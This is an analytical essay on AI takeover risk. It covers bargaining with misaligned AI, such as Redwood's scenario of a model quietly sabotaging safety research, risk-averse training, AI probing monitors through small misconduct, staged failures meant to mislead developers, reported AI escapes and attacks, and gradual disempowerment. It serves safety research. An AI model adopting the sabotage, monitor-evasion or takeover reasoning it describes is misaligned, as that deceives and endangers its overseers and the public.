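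Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own aims. A contract not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to sue in. But a court can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and the two sides can go on trading. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than either could get by attacking.

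That calculation treats distant trades as being worth as much as immediate ones. If each trade counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, trading forever is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}.$$

Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally only increase the number of trades required, but if $\gamma$ is below 0.9994, the total value of trading never reaches 5,000. An AI with a 0.1% risk of being replaced after each trade would value trading at 3,000, less than a sure victory. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it suggests that rights may have little value to an AI that expects its developer to retire it soon.

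Poor strategic skill makes peace easier, because attacking one-sidedly is worth 5,000 to the AI only if the attack always works. If it works only 20% of the time and failure leaves the AI with nothing, attacking is worth 1,000, which is less than 334 trades are worth. Even then, a side that expects an attack should strike first. Salib and Goldstein therefore also see legal rights as a public signal that people intend to trade.

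People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might, even if AI becomes better at every task, because an AI could gain by paying them to maintain its servers while it does more valuable work. The AI would no longer gain from this trade if it ran short of something people need to live, such as energy, and valued using that resource itself more than their labour.

Rights could also make an AI more dangerous. It could spend its earnings on computers, weapons or influence until it was strong enough to win a war with almost no losses, and would then have no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, an AI strong enough for this to matter would have attacked earlier. This reply is less convincing for an AI that holds back because it is a poor strategist. Rights would give it money and experience, since thousands of contracts with people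 would provide regular feedback on negotiation and trust. The law could make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but someone would have to monitor its spending.

### Deals with early misaligned AI

People could also make narrower bargains with AI systems without giving them general legal rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a company uses a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q to write software in 2028. CoCo-Q knows it is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. Nobody discovers its aims, and nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned AI, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to a takeover.

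Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q might have prevented this. The company could have paid it to reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and point out security flaws. Because an AI can't enforce a contract in court, the money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. The trustees could spend it on a cause the AI cares about, or on computing power for the AI to work out what it wants.

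CoCo-Q would have good reasons to distrust the offer. Developers often deceive AI systems in tests, and this could be another test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that developers can implant false beliefs through training, and that people could take back any money the AI hadn't spent. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a proposal for companies to attach a special tag to genuine offers and compensate AI systems they have deceived in safety tests. Salib told Transformer that even an honest deal could be bad for the AI, because developers might modify it or refuse to deploy it once it had confessed.

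People would have trouble trusting the AI too. It could demonstrate a security flaw immediately, but they might need years to find out whether it had done its best on safety research or given up all its plans for a takeover. Redwood Research suggests holding most of the payment in escrow until better tools can examine the AI's records. The *Taxonomy* post favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI confessing to misalignment might have no evidence that would convince sceptics. Paying for such evidence could also encourage an AI to misbehave so that it has something to confess.

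Ryan Greenblatt and Anthropic's Kyle Fish have tried a small deal with Claude 3 Opus. It could object to tasks it didn't want to do, backed by a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers paid the $4,000. But the money made no more difference than offering to let Claude take its objections directly to Fish. This shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but not that payment was the reason. Objecting to a task is also a much smaller concession than giving up a takeover.

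### Leaving it to a successor

CoCo-Q might do better to wait for a successor to take over than to attempt a takeover itself. This would benefit CoCo-Q only if the successor succeeded and then either shared CoCo-Q's aims or rewarded it for its help. A reward is doubtful because the two can't agree on terms before the successor exists.

CoCo-Q could instead try to shape the successor's aims while helping to train it, but it would then have its own alignment problem. Its developers had failed to give CoCo-Q the aims they wanted, and CoCo-Q would have to do better in secret, with even less feedback. Redwood Research notes that CoCo-Q might not know which aims to pass on, because it may have had little time to think about its own.

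A misaligned model's successor might also share its aims without any intervention. This is most likely for an exact copy, though copies that each aim for their own reward would still be rivals. A copy would also have the same strategic weaknesses. A model trained further from the same weights could be more capable and still have similar aims, although the extra training might change them. Redwood Research suggests making major changes to the training process between generations, so that two misaligned models are less likely to share aims.

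Whether a deal is worthwhile for an early AI depends partly on how likely a later AI is to share its aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early AI has a 1% chance of taking over, the later AI has a 40% chance, and people otherwise stay in control. Whoever wins gets all future resources. If there is a 5% chance that the later AI shares the early AI's aims, the early AI can expect 3% of those resources to serve its aims, with 1% coming from its own chance of takeover and 2% from the later AI's (5% of 40%).

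People now offer the early AI 5% of future resources if they stay in control. In return, it must give up its own takeover attempt and help halve the later AI's chance of taking over. If people keep their promise, the early AI can expect 5% in total, with 4% from the deal and 1% from the later AI. People's expected share rises from 59% to 76%. The early AI should accept if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to keep their promise.

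If the later AI instead has a 20% chance of sharing the early AI's aims, the early AI can expect 9% without the deal and 8% with it, so it should refuse even if it trusts people completely. Changing how successors are trained could therefore make earlier models more willing to cooperate.

An AI that leaves the takeover to a successor spares people an immediate attack but gives them no warning. If it weakens safety research in the meantime, as CoCo-Q does, people could end up in more danger than if it had tried to take over and failed.

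### A small gain for certain

Imagine an AI that can have 1% of all resources for certain or gamble on a 10% chance of getting everything. If it values every additional unit of resources equally, it will gamble, because 10% of everything is worth ten times as much as 1%. An AI is risk-averse in resources if each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. If the value it places on a share $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, the two options are equally good:

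$$\sqrt{0.01}=0.1\times\sqrt{1}=0.1.$$

If the value is $\sqrt[3]{x}$, the certain 1% is worth about 0.22 and the gamble is still worth 0.1, so the AI takes the 1%. In the act-or-wait model, this raises the value of never attempting a takeover, even if people offer no more resources.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, proposes training AI systems to have preferences roughly like these, as a safeguard in case they turn out misaligned. It recommends a formula in which wealth $w$ is worth $1-e^{-\alpha w}$, where a larger $\alpha$ makes the AI more averse to risk. This value can never exceed 1, however rich the AI becomes, so even control of the universe has limited appeal.

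Suppose the AI thinks it has a probability $p$ of being paid if it cooperates and a probability $q$ of success if it rebels. If failure or a broken promise leaves it with nothing, and success brings it almost unlimited wealth, it will cooperate for any payment above

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{p-q}\right),$$

provided that $p$ is greater than $q$. Forethought's example uses $\alpha=0.01$ per dollar, a 51% chance of payment and a 50% chance of successful rebellion. The required payment is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over would cooperate for about $69, even if it gave people only a 20% chance of paying.

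Poor strategic skill therefore lowers the payment needed for cooperation, but only if the AI knows its skill is poor. An AI that believes it has a 60% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of being paid will refuse any sum, even if its true chance of success is 10%. A deal can also fail if the AI is extremely risk-averse, because it might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to a 51% chance of earning $394. But developers have a lot of room for error. If $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the payment in Forethought's example would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which developers might still be able to afford for a very capable AI.

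Developers can't safely train an AI by offering it real chances to take over, so what it learns from small gambles has to generalize to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether this happens by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices. Before training, the model chose the cautious option in about 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. The most effective training methods raised this to 70%.

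Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a description of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if they had been given it. On the standard questions, the two Gemma models learned this well and the two Qwen models much less so. But when the questions took a different form, the best versions of the Qwen models chose as intended 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for Qwen models trained directly on the standard questions. For Gemma, direct training worked at least as well, and the larger character-trained model became too cautious, turning down gambles it should have accepted.

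The training also made all four models prefer more immediate rewards. This could make them less interested in a distant takeover, but also less willing to wait for a payment held in escrow. The choices involved imaginary money, so they can't show what a misaligned AI would do with a real chance to seize power.

Risk aversion could also deprive people of a warning shot. In the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs*, one reader argues that people would take a failed takeover attempt much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence obtained through a deal. A commenter on another forum's copy says that cautious AI systems might do nothing, or accept deals, until later ones take over. Risk aversion helps most if people use the time it gives them and the AI's cooperation to make its successors safer.

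### Practising on small acts

An AI could try to get the feedback it lacks by testing people's reactions to minor misconduct. It might use an hour of computing time without permission, or tell an official a harmless lie, and see whether anybody objects. It would need to record the results, perhaps in notes like those that agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests left for one another.

An AI caught practicing could lose its chance to do anything larger. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking over now and could raise this to 60% by carrying out 100 small tests. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing it, it has a 37% chance of completing them all undetected. Its overall chance of success is then 22%, slightly better than if it tried now. If each test has a 2% chance of exposing it, its overall chance falls to 8%. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make practicing worse than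 trying now.

The AI also can't tell whether silence means that nobody noticed. Suppose monitors notice 30% of its acts but react openly to only a third of those. The AI will see no reaction to 90% of its acts, but monitors will have noticed about 22% of those. Developers can add to the AI's uncertainty by creating false opportunities and watching what it does.

An AI that practises with small acts also learns mostly about small acts. A company might ignore an hour of stolen computing time but shut down a whole data centre if an AI seized control of it. An act that the AI can reverse may still leave a permanent record. An AI that practises therefore gives people many chances to stop it if they look for such records and respond to what they find, but they help to train it if they routinely excuse small violations.

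### Plans made of checkable steps

An AI could avoid relying on people's reactions by choosing only steps it can check itself, such as breaking into a server or copying its weights to another computer. Defenders can guard against many of the steps in this simple technical approach to takeover. The AI can also tell whether it has copied itself, but not whether the copy brings it closer to lasting control. CoCo-Q has this problem in Redwood Research's story, where it finds several security flaws in its data centre but no use for them promising enough to justify the risk.

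A bargain is better suited to checkable steps than a takeover attempt is. The AI can reveal one security flaw, receive a small payment and then decide whether to reveal another. Each side quickly learns whether the other keeps its word, and neither has to risk much at a time. But the payments must be too small to help the AI prepare an attack.

### Whether the alternatives also need foresight

An AI too poor at strategy to take over may also be too poor at it to choose well among these alternatives. To rely on a successor, it has to predict the aims of a system that doesn't exist yet and how that system will fare. To accept an offer of payment in ten years, it has to predict whether the foundation will survive and pay. To practise safely, it has to guess which small acts investigators will later connect. It gets little feedback on any of these judgements, so it could easily sabotage the wrong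 project or turn down a deal it should have taken.

The objection is weaker for small, immediate deals. The *Taxonomy* post argues that for these to work, an AI needs only to behave better when people offer it something and to respond to whether they follow through. It doesn't need stable aims or consistent strategic reasoning, and if it misjudges one trade, it loses only that payment. People can therefore offer simple terms and pay promptly, so that cooperation is the easiest option for a poor strategist to evaluate.

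Offering an AI a deal can work for obtaining evidence of misalignment, because a single copy can provide it in one conversation. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to obtain, because nearly every copy with a dangerous opportunity has to keep it, possibly for years. A copy that accepts the deal in one conversation may behave differently in the next.

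## Harm without a successful takeover

A misaligned AI could do harm even if human defenders defeat it, for example by releasing an engineered disease before it loses. In the formula for expected harm, this is part of $L_F$, the loss from a failed attempt. Both $L_F$ and $H_0$, the harm done without any attempt, could be large even if the hopeful argument is right.

### How a bad plan can do great damage

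Destroying things and gaining control over people take different skills. An AI could design a dangerous pathogen or disable a power grid mostly through biology and programming, where it can test much of its work. Turning the resulting chaos into lasting control takes strategic skill. An AI with only the technical skill might carry out the destructive part of its plan but fail to take control because the surviving governments don't react as it expected.

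*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an analysis that favours halting the development of more capable AI, estimates that COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million excess deaths. A takeover attempt that killed as many people and then collapsed would count as a failure in the formula. The defenders' response could add to the damage, since shutting down data centres might also stop the payments, deliveries and hospital systems that depend on them.

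Other bad plans would fail without doing much harm, and a lot depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a plan needs both an official's help, which the AI has a 10% chance of getting, and an attack on the power grid, which always works. If the AI can't reach the grid without the official, the grid goes down in 10% of attempts. If it can attack the grid first, the grid goes down every time, although the plan as a whole succeeds no more often. Defenders can therefore reduce $L_F$ by requiring human approval before an AI can reach anything destructive, so that a poor strategist faces its hardest step before it can do much damage.

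### Why a poor strategist is harder to deter

Threats work best on an AI that knows how likely its takeover attempt is to succeed. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, never trying at 20, and shutdown after a failed attempt at 0. It will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. If its true chance is 10% and it knows this, the threat of shutdown is enough to stop it, but if it believes its chance is 60%, it will try.

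To deter the overconfident AI, people would have to make failure worth −100 to it, or raise the value of never trying from 20 to 60. They may not know of anything an AI would consider that much worse than shutdown. A better offer might work, but it would have to be far more generous than what a well-informed AI would demand.

A poor strategist can also be harder to predict. Defenders can work out a competent attacker's best move and guard against it, but this wouldn't have helped the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked, because the maintainer's project was unrelated to the exercise the agent was trying to complete. Still, defenders don't always need to understand a plan to stop it. For example, a monitor that detects any unauthorized login will work however skilled the intruder is.

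### Whether people would get a warning

A failed takeover attempt could do some good if it served as a warning shot. Early writers on AI risk, especially Bostrom and Yudkowsky, mostly expected no such warning, because they imagined an AI patient enough to behave well until it was sure to win.

By 2026, some people in AI safety argued that clumsy early takeover attempts had become more likely, because a misaligned model may expect developers to replace it soon and may overrate its own abilities. If AI progress slows or stalls, there is also more time for something to go visibly wrong. These points make a dramatic warning likely enough to be worth preparing for, though they don't make it probable. Premises 1 and 2 of the hopeful argument, if true, strengthen the case for preparing.

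In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy takeover attempt, so any warning would come from a much weaker AI. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Warnings may also arrive so gradually that each seems like old news.

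The claim about superintelligence assumes that strategic skill keeps up with technical skill. An AI could be far ahead of people in engineering and still fail conspicuously through bad judgement. Such a failure would be a warning about a very dangerous system.

Their doubts about how well people learn from failure are harder to answer. They contrast AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. The UK AI Security Institute's replays of Mythos 5's attack came closer to an accident investigation, but the researchers couldn't confirm why the model had reasoned so badly.

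Even a disaster may not lead to an obvious reform. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that scientists couldn't rule out a laboratory leak as the origin of COVID-19, yet by August 2025 the world had not stopped experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

An AI could also mislead people by failing on purpose. It might attempt a takeover and let a weak safety measure appear to stop it, so that developers would rely on the same measure for a stronger model. Or it might first copy itself elsewhere, then provoke a crackdown that delayed rival AI projects while the hidden copy prepared. Both schemes require the AI to predict how people will interpret the evidence and what they will do next, which is the kind of skill it would lack if the hopeful argument is right. But a genuine failure could mislead developers in the same way. If an AI abandons an attempt for unrelated reasons just after developers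 change its instructions, they may credit the new instructions.

### What would have to follow a warning

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning to lead to effective action. The event has to be likely to happen, early enough to leave time for a response, shocking, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development. Somebody also needs to have a workable policy ready. The analysis doubts that any of the events it considers would meet all the conditions:

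| Possible warning | Why people would notice | What could weaken the response |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that somebody started with AI's help | Sudden and deadly | Nobody may be able to prove that AI was involved, and AI would help with the cure |
| AI directing military operations | Much faster targeting | Armed forces introduce it gradually and in secret, and like the results |
| Armed robots policing citizens | Frightening footage | People may blame the police or the robots' makers |
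| AI-written software that makes drones far deadlier | Easy victories over older drones | Governments may want the software for themselves |
| An AI-assisted attack on vital infrastructure | Shortages and disruption | People are used to cyberattacks, and may ask for more AI to defend against them |

This test is demanding because a warning counts as successful in the analysis only if it leads to action that averts the danger from superintelligence. A smaller response, such as better monitoring, could still make the next attempt less likely to succeed.

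In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and reactions were mixed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts had thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, the US House of Representatives had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

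In *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended less drastic steps, including mandatory incident reports, oversight of models that companies use only internally, and more money for the government's AI testing centre. That centre had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS also noted that OpenAI apparently didn't know what its models had done until Hugging Face described the attack publicly about a week later.

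The momentum didn't last. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election. In November, two senators from opposing parties still urged the White House to launch a national effort against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Greig and Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*. Better defences would hinder any attacker, but they wouldn't reveal which models were misaligned. Because the July incident did little damage, the response to it can't show how governments would respond to a disaster.

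Slow responses are costly because they let a poor strategist keep trying. In the earlier model of repeated attempts, where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure ends the campaign with probability $s$, the expected number of failed attempts is

$$\frac{1-p}{p+s(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.05$ and $s=0.5$, the expected number of failed attempts is 1.8 and the chance of an eventual takeover is 9.5%. Lowering $s$ to 0.1 raises these to 6.6 and 34%. If we assign invented losses of 100 to a takeover and 5 to each failure, expected harm rises from about 19 to about 67.

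Governments could raise $s$ by deciding in advance how to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts would list behaviours that might signal a loss of control, record which ones had occurred, and match safeguards to the evidence. Gruetzemacher (2026) offers a plan for containing and neutralizing an AI that has escaped, along with ways to make infrastructure and institutions more resilient. Agreeing on such measures beforehand would make it harder to dismiss each incident as only slightly worse than the last.

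### Getting what people can measure

People could also lose control without any attempt at takeover. Paul Christiano describes how in *What failure looks like* (2019). If someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and see which ones work. If they want to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error is much less useful. AI makes it cheap to try huge numbers of strategies, so it widens the gap between goals that people can measure and goals that they can't:

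| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether a message persuades someone | Whether it helps them find the truth |
| How satisfied people say they are | Whether they live good lives |
| Reported crime | Crime that the police actually prevent |
| Wealth on paper | Real control over resources |

At first, people notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it. As AI systems become more complex, this becomes too hard for people, so they hand the task to AI, which again pursues something measurable. Police systems might suppress complaints instead of crime, and investors might pay advisers who merely convince them that their money is having an effect. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, so even experts may disagree about whether anything is wrong.

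This account starts from much the same observation as the hopeful argument, that AI improves fastest where it gets quick feedback. Weak feedback on long-range results may stop an AI from planning a successful takeover, but it also stops AI from learning which policies serve people well over decades. Companies and governments will still use AI for the goals it is good at achieving. The uneven skill that lowers $P(\text{success})$ can therefore raise $H_0$.

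Christiano also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence and gain it at first by being useful. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could then make some automated systems fail, and those failures could spread to others. Once people could no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems would have no reason to keep cooperating. No single AI would need to plan the collapse. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

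### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence even without a sudden, large jump in AI capabilities. They point out that people control institutions partly through votes and purchases, and partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on its citizens as workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. That reason weakens if AI does the work instead.

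Companies could replace workers and then managers with AI, while AI comes to produce most of the culture people consume and officials leave more of government to automated systems. Each change can speed up the others, since money buys political influence and culture shapes what voters accept. Kulveit and colleagues think people's resulting loss of influence could be permanent, even if no AI planned it.

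The small annual changes would be easy to overlook. If people lost 3% of their remaining influence every year, they would have 74% of it after ten years and 40% after thirty.

### Poor strategists with powerful tools

Wei Dai, who thinks almost nobody plans well over long horizons, argues that people could ruin the future even if no better planner took control of it. They might build something they can't control, such as a doomsday nuclear weapon or mirror life. Mirror life would consist of artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, and immune systems might not recognize it.

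AI could make a catastrophe more likely by speeding up invention without improving judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people develop two potentially catastrophic technologies in a decade and have a 1% chance of fatally mishandling each. Their risk of catastrophe over the decade is about 2%. If AI helps them develop twenty such technologies in that time and their judgement stays the same, the risk rises to about 18%. To keep it at 2%, they would have to cut the chance of mishandling each technology to about 0.1%.

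Dai worries more about losses that are harder to see. People might lose touch with their values through gradual cultural change, or ask AI to help make their present values permanent before they have thought them through. An AI that is good at persuasion but bad at philosophy would be especially dangerous here. That combination is plausible because AI gets quick, clear feedback on persuasion but not on philosophy.

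Dai accepts that current AI's lack of long-range strategic skill is lucky. If that skill had come automatically with other human-like abilities, AI might already be planning to kill people. The lack of it gives people extra time, which they may or may not use to get better at planning themselves.

In the earlier example, the lower chance of a successful takeover reduced expected harm from 6.25 to about 2. If the same strategic weakness raised $H_0$ from 1 to more than about 5.3, it would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why a lower chance of takeover isn't enough to establish that people are safer.

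### Objections to the slow scenarios

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that everyone could lose power unless AI was misaligned. People would still own companies and shares after AI had replaced their labour, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The post considers it more likely that a small group of owners and officials would keep power while most people lost it. It roughly estimates that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also argues that people could fix a gradual problem as it emerged, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might improve them.

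Much of this optimism relies on truthful, superintelligent advisers who would warn leaders heading for disaster. But if AI stays weak at long-range judgement, which is the premise of the hopeful argument, its advice could be honest and still wrong. The two arguments are therefore compatible only if foreseeing a slow decline is much easier than planning a takeover. That may be true of some warning signs, such as a steady fall in workers' share of income, but it is less plausible for a gradual change in people's values.

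Defenders of the disempowerment argument reply that competition may force leaders to ignore good advice. One imagines two rival teams of people and AI. The first asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the second does the same but requires that people stay in charge. If that requirement slows the second team down, the first will win, but its people may no longer control it. A critic answers that shareholders and politicians want power for themselves and would vote against arrangements that took it away.

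*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that any individual would be almost powerless against a society united against them, but that this rarely happens because people don't collude that well. AI systems in China and America probably wouldn't either, so checks and balances should last. This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems will conspire, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a conspiracy, because companies can all replace their workers without coordinating.

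A different complaint is that these scenarios treat people as passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would correct it, such as protest and political conflict. To see how much this matters, suppose people lose a fraction $d$ of their remaining influence each year and win back a fraction $g$ of what they have lost. Their influence eventually settles at

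$$\frac{g}{g+d}.$$

If $d$ is 3%, people keep 80% of their influence when $g$ is 12% and half when $g$ is 3%. But winning influence back may take influence, because people without money or useful labour have less to bargain with. If the amount they regain is also proportional to the influence they still have, their influence settles at $1-d/g$ instead. They then keep 75% if $g$ is 12% and eventually lose everything if $g$ is 3%. Early resistance could therefore matter far more than later resistance.

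Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come before advanced AI arrives, from how people react to the prospect of it. A movement that stopped companies from handing over control could protect human influence, but a violent struggle over AI could do great harm even if no AI system ever tried to take over.
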